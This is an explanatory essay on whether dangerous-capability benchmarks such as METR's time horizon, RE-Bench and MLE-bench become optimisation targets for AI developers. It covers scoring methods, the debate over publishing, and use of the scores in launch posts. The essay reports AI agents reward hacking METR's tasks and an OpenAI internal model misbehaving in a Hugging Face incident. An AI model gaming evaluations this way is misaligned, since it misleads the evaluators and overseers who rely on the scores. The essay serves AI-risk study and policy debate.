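# Whether dangerous-capability benchmarks become hill-climbing targets for AI developers

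## What the three benchmarks measure and why they were published

METR's time horizon, RE-Bench and MLE-bench measure how well AI systems do software and machine-learning work without human help. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, made the first two, and the company OpenAI made the third. They made each one partly to warn of systems that could act alone for long periods or speed up AI research. Critics say that developers now treat the scores as goals, which brings such systems sooner. Defenders reply that developers wanted these abilities anyway.

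All three benchmarks are dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system can do something that could enable severe harm. The harm here is indirect. A system that can complete long tasks unsupervised could also complete long harmful tasks. AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, could leave people less time to prepare for each new generation. Developers usually report results on such tests in a launch post, which publicly announces a model, and in a system card, a longer technical and safety report released with it.

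Hill-climbing means repeatedly changing a model or its training and keeping whatever raises a chosen score. Hill-climbing on one of these benchmarks raises two concerns. It could make models better at the underlying work, and therefore more dangerous. It could also raise the score without improving that ability much, so that the score overstates the danger. The second concern is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it. Reward hacking, which is getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended, is an extreme case. Held-out tasks, which developers could not have seen or trained on, help distinguish real improvement from inflated scores, so it matters which parts of each benchmark are public.

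### How METR computes a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that METR predicts the model would complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a financial back-testing program run much faster on graphics chips.

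METR first paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and collected more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that suits quantities that differ by multiples. Kwa and colleagues had no human times for 21 of the tasks, so they used researchers' estimates.

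Next, METR runs the model on the same tasks inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work step by step as an agent. METR repeats each task several times, about eight in the original paper, and counts each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets a pass mark at roughly human performance.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

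P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Fitting finds the h and b that best match the model's record. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the formula gives one half, so h is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

For a model with h = 2 hours and b = 0.7, a one-hour task is one halving below the horizon, so the difference of logarithms is 1 and the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + exp(−0.7)), or about 67%. The rate falls to about 33% for a four-hour task, which is one doubling above the horizon, and to about 20% for an eight-hour task. The model reaches 80% only on tasks of about half an hour, a quarter of its two-hour 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter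 than their 50% horizons.

The formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for the AI system. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about two and thirty minutes and climbs steadily elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

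The time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for how long an agent can run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts new measurements, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a "two-hour task" in well under two hours. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

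The time horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs automated, because the tasks come almost entirely from software, machine learning and security. They are self-contained and a computer can check whether they succeeded, while most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody can score automatically. The human times also come from people new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. In a later METR note, Thomas Kwa put those for operating a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter.

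The stated purpose is safety. Kwa and colleagues noted that many leading developers have committed to using measured capabilities to decide what safeguards their systems need, and they called robust benchmarks "the foundation for responsible AI governance and risk mitigation". But they chose to forecast when AI would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) because a system at that level might both produce large economic value and be capable of catastrophic actions. A developer who wants the economic value therefore has reason to raise the same number that safety researchers monitor as a sign of danger.

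METR publishes its analysis code and raw results, and keeps some of its tasks private. When it tests a model whose weights anyone can download, it looks for a hosting company that retains no data, so that the private tasks do not leak. It adjusts the scaffold on a small development set of tasks and takes the score from a separate, larger set. Human reviewers check runs that look like reward hacking. These precautions protect the measurement from leaks and from METR's own tuning, but a developer can still train on similar tasks that it makes itself.

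### RE-Bench and MLE-bench

RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) is a standalone evaluation that also supplies seven of the hardest tasks in the original time-horizon suite. Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published it in November 2024. Each of its seven environments sets a machine-learning research problem with no single right answer. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), a survey of evaluation tools, describes the aim as lowering either a model's loss (its error on data) or a program's running time. Agents can succeed to different degrees, and their results are compared with those of human experts who worked on the same problem. For the time horizon, METR rates every RE-Bench task at eight hours and counts an agent's run as a success only if it reaches the average score of human runs that lasted seven to nine hours.

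The paper's subtitle, "Evaluating frontier AI R&D capabilities of language model agents against human experts", describes its purpose. Wijk and colleagues built the benchmark because developers' safety policies single out the automation of AI research as an ability to watch for, yet few tests of it existed. They released the environments and the human data openly, so outsiders can check the results and developers can practise on the tasks. An open-ended score also suits hill-climbing rather well, because there is nearly always a slightly better solution to find.

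MLE-bench takes its tasks from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given set of data. To build the benchmark, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started with 5,673 finished competitions, discarded the less carefully vetted ones, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. They judged that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours for 22 of these, in two to ten hours for 38, and in more than ten hours for 15, not counting the time spent training models. The 22 quickest tasks form the "Lite" set, which they recommend to anyone who finds the full benchmark too expensive.

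The agent gets the competition's description and data, up to 24 hours and, in the original experiments, one graphics processor. It submits a file of predictions. A grading program scores the file and looks up where that score would have placed on the human leaderboard. The main result is the medal rate, the share of competitions in which the agent's entry would have earned at least a bronze. Bronze meant the top 10% in a competition with a thousand or more teams and the top 40% in one with fewer than 250.

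Kaggle competitions show Goodhart's law on a small scale. Many have a public leaderboard that entrants can check during the competition and a private one that determines the final ranking. Chan and colleagues found that people's entries sometimes fitted the public leaderboard too closely, so they used the private one for their comparison. They also set aside seven other competitions so that developers could build agents without tuning them to the 75 in the benchmark.

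In 2024 the best combination, OpenAI's o1-preview model with a scaffold called AIDE, had a medal rate of 16.9%. A developer can raise the medal rate substantially by changing only the scaffold. GPT-4o's rate was 0.8% in one general-purpose scaffold, 4.4% in another and 8.7% in AIDE, which is designed for Kaggle competitions and keeps prompting the model to improve its entry.

Chan and colleagues wrote that agents able to solve such problems might bring "a great acceleration in scientific progress", and that this called for a careful understanding of what models can do before developers deploy them. They proposed MLE-bench as "a measure for model autonomy" under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, and pointed to similar uses under the policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

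MLE-bench has the most public material of the three benchmarks. OpenAI released the code, and Kaggle's users have posted many successful solutions. Kaggle often keeps a competition's original test data secret, so Chan and colleagues made new test sets from the public training data, usually a tenth of it, which means the answers to those tests are public too. They forbade agents to look up solutions online and disqualified any entry whose code was more than 60% similar to one of the leading public solutions. These rules address copying during a run, but it is harder to detect whether a model already learned from the solutions in training. None of the 75 competitions is strictly held-out.

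### The figures in November 2026

When METR first published the time horizon in March 2025, the best public model had a horizon of about an hour. The longest horizon among leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2's was two seconds. A later version of Kwa and colleagues' paper added OpenAI's o3, whose horizon of 110 minutes was above the long-run trend. For 2024 models alone, the doubling time was 143 days, a little under five months.

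Models then outgrew the tasks. Most tasks in the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and by May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, used a harder suite and reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold when it doubles every seven months.

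The new suite includes tasks far longer than the old ones and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported weaker results on the judgement tasks. Faisal (2026) noted in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. Faisal also relayed a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

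The one-month mark that Kwa and colleagues chose in 2025, which is 167 working hours, is now fairly close. Their long-run trend put it between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Going from a 40-hour working week to 167 hours takes about two doublings, and at 3.6 months each that would be in 2027. This extrapolation is crude and combines figures from two different sets of tasks.

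## The arguments about publishing, and a survey of experts

Objections to publishing dangerous-capability scores tend to mix three claims: that developers game the scores, that the scores lead developers to work on improving the ability itself, and that graphs of the scores bring money and urgency to the whole field even if no developer trains for the test.

Gaming and redirected effort have opposite implications. Suppose METR reports a horizon of 20 hours. If the developer inflated that figure and a fair one would be ten hours, the alarm comes one doubling too early, or 3.6 months at the rate METR reported in November 2026. If the developer instead worked on long tasks and its model really improved at them, the figure is accurate and the danger has arrived sooner than it otherwise would have. New held-out tasks can expose an inflated score, but they don't prevent redirected effort, and harder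 tasks may even give developers a better target. Both can happen at once, when training on METR-like tasks raises ability slightly but the score much more.

Some critics think the horizon is a poor measure even if nobody games it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to contrived tasks and to human completion times from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. *How to game the METR plot* complains that people draw sweeping conclusions from just 14 samples. So few samples would also make the figure fairly easy to inflate. These criticisms make the graph less reliable as a warning, but it can still attract investment as readily as a sound graph could.

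### Which abilities developers want anyway

Developers gain little from a higher score on a test of bioweapons knowledge, because few customers want that knowledge and a high score brings pressure for costly safeguards. A company that uses such a test to improve its product will usually make it less hazardous, so the company's commercial interest is roughly in line with the public's interest.

The two interests conflict over autonomy. Customers pay for agents that finish long jobs unsupervised, and a model that is good at AI research helps its developer even before it is sold. The time horizon, RE-Bench and MLE-bench all measure these kinds of abilities, so they are much more likely targets for hill-climbing than a bioweapons test.

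But the same commercial demand makes it harder to blame the benchmarks. A company that already wants agents to handle longer tasks gets little extra motive from METR's graph, and the large developers have their own private tests. A public benchmark speeds up development only where it changes a decision, for example by exposing a weakness that a company's own tests had missed or by persuading a smaller developer to enter the field. Defenders of publishing add that developers don't share the results of their private tests, so outsiders learn more from a public benchmark than developers do.

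### The critics' case and the comparison with Moore's law

The researcher Cole Wyeth finds METR's measurements very helpful for predicting AI progress, but has called the time horizon close to the last benchmark that developers should be optimising. It rewards acting independently over long periods on tasks relevant to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Wyeth assumed that the leading companies already ran similar tests internally, but worried that a well-known public score would become the standard way to compare different companies' models.

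*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who wrote one of METR's tasks, argues more broadly that the time-horizon graph helps investors and AI companies more than the general public, who can already judge current AI by using it. To see whose decisions the graph informs, the essayist looked at the most influential writing that cites it. Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times that technology optimists had seized on the graph as a sign that human-level AI was close, while people worried about safety read it as a warning. An Atlantic article used it as evidence against an AI bubble, and the venture capital firm Sequoia presented it as a reason to bet on agents. The best counter-argument the essayist could find was that governments also learn from the graph, and that they probably serve their citizens better than private companies do.

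The essay's central comparison is between METR's graph and Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore ran a semiconductor company, and the essayist argues that the industry treated his observation as a schedule. Carver Mead, who coined the name, said in 1992 that the curve was "about what you're allowed to believe". In 2000 Moore called it a self-fulfilling prophecy: "Companies recognize if they don't move that fast, they fall behind." The essayist thinks METR's graph also helps cause the progress it predicts, even if no developer trains on the tasks.

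Moore's law could speed up an industry in two ways, and the time horizon shares only one of them. The one it doesn't share is helping companies plan. A chipmaker that expected a certain transistor density in the next generation of chips could order equipment and design products to match, and its suppliers could work to the same date. A time horizon is a poor basis for such planning because evaluators estimate it after a model exists, whereas engineers specify density. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put the error bars at about a factor of two or worse. A team trying to hit 16 hours might not be able to tell whether it had reached 16 or 8.

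The fitted curve is also hard to use as an engineering target. METR explained that a model can improve on the long tasks it usually fails and still end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the curve has only two parameters. Better performance on long tasks flattens the whole curve, which then predicts more failures on short tasks. METR has also changed its tasks since 2025, so a target set on the old suite would not apply directly to the new one.

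The other mechanism works through what developers believe, and the comparison holds up better here. A board needs only a rough number to believe that its competitors will have far more capable agents next year. Mead and Moore were mostly describing this kind of pressure, which persists even when measurements are noisy.

A commenter on *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* replied that METR published the graph on 19 March 2025, after the release of every model on it, so it cannot have caused the trend it first showed. This is correct, and most of the recent speed-up also came before anyone had seen the graph. Among 2024 models alone, the doubling time had already fallen from seven months to under five, compared with 3.6 months in the recent trend on METR's newer tasks. The graph may have contributed to the rest of the speed-up, but so may larger budgets and better training methods, and the trend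 line does not show how much each contributed.

The commenter also argued that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, are closer to physics than to Moore's law because they do not depend on anyone's will. This argument is less convincing, because a scaling law describes how well a model will perform with a given amount of computing power, but people still have to decide to pay for that power. The essayist claims that the graph influences their decision.

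### METR's side of the argument

Replying to Wyeth in a personal capacity, a METR researcher accepted that a well-known benchmark would create some hype during a boom. The researcher still thought the project did far more good than harm, because AI companies already believed in recursive self-improvement and aimed for it, while the public did not know that it might be feasible within a few years and could learn this from the graph.

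The researcher also described what we would see if the main effect were to draw investment into self-improving AI. Companies would ask METR how to make their models more agentic, business customers would choose models by time horizon, and leaked or published company roadmaps would contain targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter. These tests are useful because they could produce evidence against METR, and the public record on them is mixed. But they are better at detecting a benchmark that steers engineering than one that draws in capital, because an investor can put money into AI because of the graph without asking METR for advice or writing a roadmap.

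METR made several choices that limit the graph's use as a scoreboard. It did not colour the models by company or publish a leaderboard. It also discussed risks in the paper and added caveats in later studies. The researcher had considered releasing numbers less often, seeking less publicity or making a worse benchmark, but found none of these options appealing at the time.

An earlier proposal went further. In 2023, when METR was called ARC Evals, a commenter worried that companies would compete for the best result on its tests and suggested publishing only the best result any model achieved on each task. The team replied that it had so far published only how many agents completed each task, which also made companies hard to compare. METR now publishes a horizon for each named model, which gives readers much more information but also lets anyone compile the leaderboard that METR declined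 to publish.

The researcher said in the reply that more agentic models had misbehaved a little less than expected, so the graph was unlikely to push them past a danger threshold soon. That argument is less convincing now, because in 2026 OpenAI and METR both reported on a serious incident, involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in which one of OpenAI's internal models misbehaved.

The claim that companies "already believe" also assumes that everyone in a company agrees. Its leaders may be aiming for self-improving AI while many of its researchers think the idea is far-fetched, and a persuasive graph could change how those researchers spend their time. One critic relays a senior Anthropic employee's guess that the company would move about twice as fast if all its staff fully grasped how close such systems might be. The guess is second-hand and nobody can check it, but it suggests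 that some people inside the companies might learn something from the graph.

There is reasonable evidence that the numbers reach people outside the industry. METR's Beth Barnes gave an interview, *The most important graph in AI right now* (2025), a month before METR published the time horizon. She warned listeners not to assume that experts had the situation under control. Policymakers were then largely unaware of figures that Silicon Valley was already discussing. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, later drew on the time horizon, and its audience included the US vice president, according to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*. The newsletter *AI #157* (2026) quotes someone who heard Senator Bernie Sanders mention the METR plot at a town hall.

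It is more doubtful that politicians act on what they hear. A law can refer to a benchmark, so a legislator who thinks AI will never become dangerous can still agree to restrictions that apply only above a certain score. In the discussion that followed Charlie Guthmann's *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (2026), where EV means expected value, Michael Dickens doubted that any score would cause alarm. Dickens pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently found that their latest models might cross thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction, and had released them anyway. Dickens also guessed that politicians care more about what AI can visibly do than about benchmark results. If so, publishing still has most of its drawbacks but few of its benefits.

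### Christiano's estimate

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing information about AI capabilities are 5 to 10 times larger than the harms of acceleration. He led the Alignment Research Center at the time and wrote at the request of its ARC Evals team, but expressed only his own views.

The estimate rests on large benefits and fairly small harms. Christiano thought a realistic improvement in people's understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent, because developers who underestimate their systems take too few precautions and governments respond to demonstrated danger. The main harm would be faster progress, but the people pushing hardest for it already had a good sense of what models could do. They were also running short of chips and trained staff, so extra enthusiasm would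 add less and less speed. Christiano did not derive the ratio from these points and said the essay was not a complete or convincing argument.

Christiano also estimated what would happen if better language-model agents sped up AI by one day now. In 2023 he thought companies might be spending billions on models and only millions on agents, which would leave many cheap improvements to agents unused. An improvement made now can't speed up progress later, when investment rises. He guessed that speeding up AI by a day now would slow it by half a day later, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that an extra day later is worth about twice as much as one now, because researchers will have dangerous systems to study and governments will be paying attention.

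The net effect is rv − 1, where r is the number of days regained and v is the value of a later day relative to one now. Christiano's central guesses give 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the trade breaks even. The table shows the net effect for different values of r and v, in units of one day now.

| Days regained later | Later day worth the same | Worth twice as much | Worth four times as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
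| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

If later days are worth double, the result across Christiano's range runs from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. The last column reflects his view that a later day might often be worth much more than double. The calculation can therefore support either side, depending on a quantity that nobody has measured.

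In a footnote to the essay, Christiano noted that the number of days regained could be negative, and that it should be lower in areas that already receive heavy investment, because they have less room to expand later. Agents were arguably a neglected area in 2023, but by 2026 they were among the leading developers' main products. Speeding them up therefore probably regains less time than it once did, which suggests that the half-day guess is now too high. If the figure fell to −0.25, meaning that a day's acceleration now caused a further quarter-day of acceleration later, the net loss would be 1.5 days.

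Another reason Christiano was fairly relaxed about agents was that he expected developers to build them from steps that people could follow, with a model doing each step and passing on its result in readable form. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that supports discussion of AI risk, instead expected developers to train agents end to end, rewarding them for results in complicated environments without specifying the steps. Such agents would be hard to audit, and Habryka thought this was among the worst ways for AI to develop. Christiano replied that end-to-end training would probably make only a marginal difference to performance.

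Developers have since moved far in the direction Habryka expected. For Grok 4, released in 2025, xAI used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes, as for its initial training. OpenAI describes GPT-5.3 as "optimized for agentic coding tasks", according to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. A commenter there noted that METR had tried the companies' own scaffolds, Codex and Claude Code, and found no significant advantage over its standard scaffold. On those tasks, at least, the gains seem to come mostly from the models. Christiano was right that written reasoning and tool use would matter more and more. He also thought agents might become as useful as people before reward hacking was serious, but reward hacking has already spoiled some of METR's measurements.

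Habryka still thought that sharing information about capabilities was good overall, and Christiano said that the case for informing people did not depend on agents being safe. Their disagreement therefore removes one reason to be relaxed about acceleration but does not affect the main argument for publishing.

### The 2023 survey

In 2023, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, surveyed other people in the field on this question. She wanted to fund better benchmarks for language-model agents and research on AI's real-world effects. She expected this work to bring superhuman AI sooner, but thought the benefits were worth it. She consulted others before going ahead to guard against the unilateralist's curse. When many people could each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them is likely to take it, even if most of the others think it unwise.

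Cotra wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on existential risk from AI for several years, and 30 answered. The survey asked for their considered view of the programme, leaving aside other uses of the money. Eleven called it positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea, one leaned negative and nobody chose plain "negative". Their first instincts were more divided, as 16 liked the idea at once and 11 felt torn or found it complicated.

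Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, supporters would still have been a majority, at 25 of 47 (53%). The sample is a bigger limitation. Cotra tried to include academics, policy specialists, company staff and known sceptics, but everyone she chose already worked on AI risk. Some had a stake in the answer. The respondents who agreed to be named included Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Christiano, whose essay had just made the case for sharing. Cotra disclosed that she was married to Christiano, and for that reason barred ARC Evals from applying for the grants. She has since joined METR, as she mentions in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

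The wording also matters, because Cotra's email told people that she expected the work to speed up AI and thought the benefits outweighed the harm. The survey is therefore good evidence that many informed people supported her plan and would accept some acceleration in exchange for better measurement. It does not measure how much acceleration a benchmark causes. It also came before the time horizon existed, so respondents were not judging a famous graph that investors quote.

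In the written answers, Habryka leaned in favour of the programme. He thought it would probably be good to fund smaller runs costing less than about $1 million, but bad to fund something like a $5 million run training a frontier model in many game environments. Jonathan Uesato supported the programme and was even more confident about dangerous-capability evaluations, because they focus more on safety and do less to advance general ability. Nate Soares had no idea whether the programme would help. He thought evaluations might create a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for what to do once they detected dangerous capabilities.

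## How developers and investors use the results

Developers mostly advertise new models with results from tests of coding and professional work. They also cite dangerous-capability benchmarks when the results are flattering, and at least one large investor has based a forecast on METR's graph. This shows that the scores have commercial value, but it is much weaker evidence of what developers aim for in training.

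### What companies put in launch posts

OpenAI emphasized coding when it released GPT-5 to software developers in August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) reported scores of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in existing software, and 88% on Aider polyglot, which tests code editing in several programming languages. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5.2, released in December, scored 55.6% on the related SWE-Bench Pro, almost five points above GPT-5.1.

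By November 2026 OpenAI was also competing on price. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised "a new standard for professional work" and better results with less output to pay for. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the main comparison was on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost.

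A company probably opens a launch post with the results it expects customers to care about, but it can still report a time horizon or a medal rate further down or in a system card. Agents' Last Exam also tests some of the same ability as METR's tasks, since both require an agent to complete many steps alone. A developer that tuned its models for that exam would probably raise their time horizons too, even if METR had never published a graph.

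The Chinese company MiniMax used one of the three benchmarks in its launch post for M2.7, a model released in 2026. The post includes a medal rate on MLE-bench Lite, the 22 quickest competitions in MLE-bench, but no METR time horizon or RE-Bench score.

MiniMax presented M2.7 as its first model to take a large part in its "self-evolution". In the company's reinforcement-learning team, a researcher discusses an idea with an agent, which then searches the literature, launches the experiment, reads the logs and fixes bugs. MiniMax estimated that M2.7 can handle 30% to 50% of this work. In another project, the model improved a programming scaffold without human help. For more than 100 rounds, it studied failures, changed the scaffold's code, ran an evaluation and decided whether to keep the change. MiniMax reported that this hill-climbing led to a 30% improvement on its internal tests.

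MiniMax next described using MLE-bench Lite as an early test of how far such autonomy could go. It built a simple scaffold in which the agent wrote a memory file after each attempt, criticised its results and used the criticism to plan the next attempt. The company ran the 22 competitions three times, allowing 24 hours per run. The best run won nine gold medals, five silver and one bronze, and the average medal rate was 66.6%. MiniMax ranked this behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (75.7%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (71.2%), and level with Google's Gemini 3.1.

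The differences in this ranking are small enough that they could easily come from chance or from the scaffold. Three runs of 22 competitions make 66 attempts, and the percentages match 50 medals for Opus 4.6, 47 for GPT-5.4 and 44 for M2.7, so each model was about one medal per run behind the one above it. MiniMax does not say which scaffold the other models used, and GPT-4o's medal rate in the original experiments varied widely with the scaffold.

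MiniMax's use of the result is fairly close to what the critics describe. MiniMax credited OpenAI with the benchmark but did not mention that it was meant as a warning sign. A risk report could have cited the high score as a reason for caution, but MiniMax used it to show progress towards a future in which AI systems handle data, training and evaluation "without human involvement".

MiniMax may have trained M2.7 for coding and agent work in general, then run several benchmarks and published the good results, so we can't conclude that it trained the model to win Kaggle medals. The scaffold is the one part that MiniMax clearly built for this kind of test. A company can also train hard for a benchmark and never mention it in public.

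### Anthropic and the Mythos Preview result

The best-known case of advertising with a METR result concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. About a month later, in May, Alex Albert of Anthropic posted that an early snapshot of the model had more than twice the time horizon of the next best model at 80% reliability. This account comes from *Claude Mythos Preview Doubles METR Time Horizon at 80% Success*, an AI-generated article on gentic.news, which attributes the claim to Anthropic and says the company did not disclose the absolute figures.

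There was a reasonable technical reason to quote the 80% figure. When METR added Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May, it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A model with a 50% horizon at that limit would have an 80% horizon of only about three to four hours, and METR has more tasks in that range.

A twofold lead is also large enough to be informative. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than that interval suggests, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, a lead of 10% or 20% would mean almost nothing, and a developer that advertised one would be misleading its customers.

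Claiming to have doubled the next best result ranks a model first, even though METR declined to publish a leaderboard. It also uses METR's risk measurement to promote the product, although a doubled time horizon is equally a reason to examine the model's safeguards more closely.

### METR's publication lag

A developer can run MLE-bench in-house and have a score ready for launch day, but it cannot produce an official time horizon this way because METR keeps some of the tasks private and runs the evaluation on its own schedule.

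METR now runs each task six times, or about 1,000 runs per model. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks, although in theory the runs take a day, because the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and reviewers have to check suspicious runs for reward hacking. The table compares each model's release date with the date METR added it to its public results.

| Model | Release or announcement | METR result | Gap |
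| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | Two to three months |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 31 days |

METR also does not measure a time horizon for every model. It gives priority to evaluations that people will use to assess risks from autonomy. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent releases without a time horizon, and METR advises readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

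These gaps make the time horizon a poor tool for launch-day advertising, because a company might wait two months for a number or never get one. But METR must have tested GPT-5 before its release to have a figure ready, so a developer can improve its chances of a prompt result by offering early access. Early access is good for safety because it lets outsiders examine a model before the public can use it, but developers also have an incentive to offer it so they can use the result in marketing.

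Outsiders sometimes estimate a model's time horizon before METR publishes its own measurement. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Donahue (2026) predicted a horizon of about 16 hours by relating earlier models' METR results to their general capability scores. A forum commenter got 34 hours from the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, but warned that the true figure "could really be anything" because scores on that test level off below 100%. Another writer converted the jump in a general capability index into 2.86 doublings of Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, which gave about 87 hours.

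The highest of these guesses is more than five times the lowest. The guesses show how much people, including those with nothing to sell, wanted a time horizon for the new model. Because such guesses circulate too, METR only partly controls which numbers people see, however careful it is about what it publishes.

### Human working time as a yardstick

A developer can adopt METR's idea of measuring progress in human working time without using METR's scores. OpenAI has done this in public.

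In a late 2025 broadcast (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that one good way to think about progress was the "time horizon" of the tasks models can perform, measured by how long those tasks would take people. He put the current models at about five hours and expected the figure to keep rising rapidly. He said OpenAI's goals were to have, by September 2026, an AI research intern that could meaningfully speed up its researchers and, by March 2028, a fully automated AI researcher. In September 2026 the company announced that it had met the first goal.

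The phrase is METR's, and METR's graph had probably made it familiar, but the number came from elsewhere. Pachocki supported it by pointing to models that matched the best contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest with five-hour sessions. METR's estimate for GPT-5, then a few months old, was less than half as long. If Pachocki had been using METR's measurements to guide OpenAI's work, he would presumably have quoted them.

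OpenAI had also measured tasks in human time before METR's graph existed. MLE-bench, which it published in 2024, sorted competitions by how many hours an experienced engineer would need. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reported agents' results on internal research tasks by the hours a person would take. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reported success on two of three AI research tasks that would require more than 40 hours. Working time is a natural unit for anyone who wants to know how much labour a system can replace, so its spread is fairly weak evidence of METR's influence.

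The goals look independent of METR's graph. Pachocki described OpenAI as an organisation working on automating research, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the two dates "the core thrust of our research program". Each goal is defined by a job that the AI should be able to do, and neither depends on a score that METR could withhold. Pachocki's reason for pursuing them was faster scientific discovery, which OpenAI would want even without the graph. METR may still have influenced how ambitious the dates were, since a steady public trend makes such targets look achievable, but nothing in the broadcast shows this.

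This case supports the defenders on whether benchmarks lead developers to pursue a capability. It does little to ease the critics' worry, because METR and OpenAI measure roughly the same ability, and OpenAI has given dates by which it wants its models to have that ability.

### Sequoia's forecast

Investors have used METR's trend line to predict what AI agents will be able to do. In *2026*, an essay published in January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia argued that agents able to work for long periods are "functionally AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They called the performance of such agents the one exponential curve to bet on, and cited METR's finding that it doubles about every seven months. From this they predicted that agents could reliably complete a day of expert work by 2028, a year's worth by 2034 and a century's worth by 2037.

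The essay puts agents' reliable working time at about 30 minutes in January 2026. Reaching an eight-hour day takes four doublings, which at seven months each would take 28 months and end in the spring of 2028. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026, they would take just over 14 months and end in the spring of 2027. The date for a century of work, about 200,000 hours, would move from 2037 to around 2031. The forecast is a weak basis for any particular date because it shifts so much with the doubling time.

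Grady and Huang also left out some of METR's qualifications. They wrote of agents working "reliably" but did not give a success rate, while METR's main figure is the task length at which a model fails half the time. They applied a trend from software tasks to recruiting, law and medicine, and extended it to a century of work when METR's tasks could barely measure a few days' worth.

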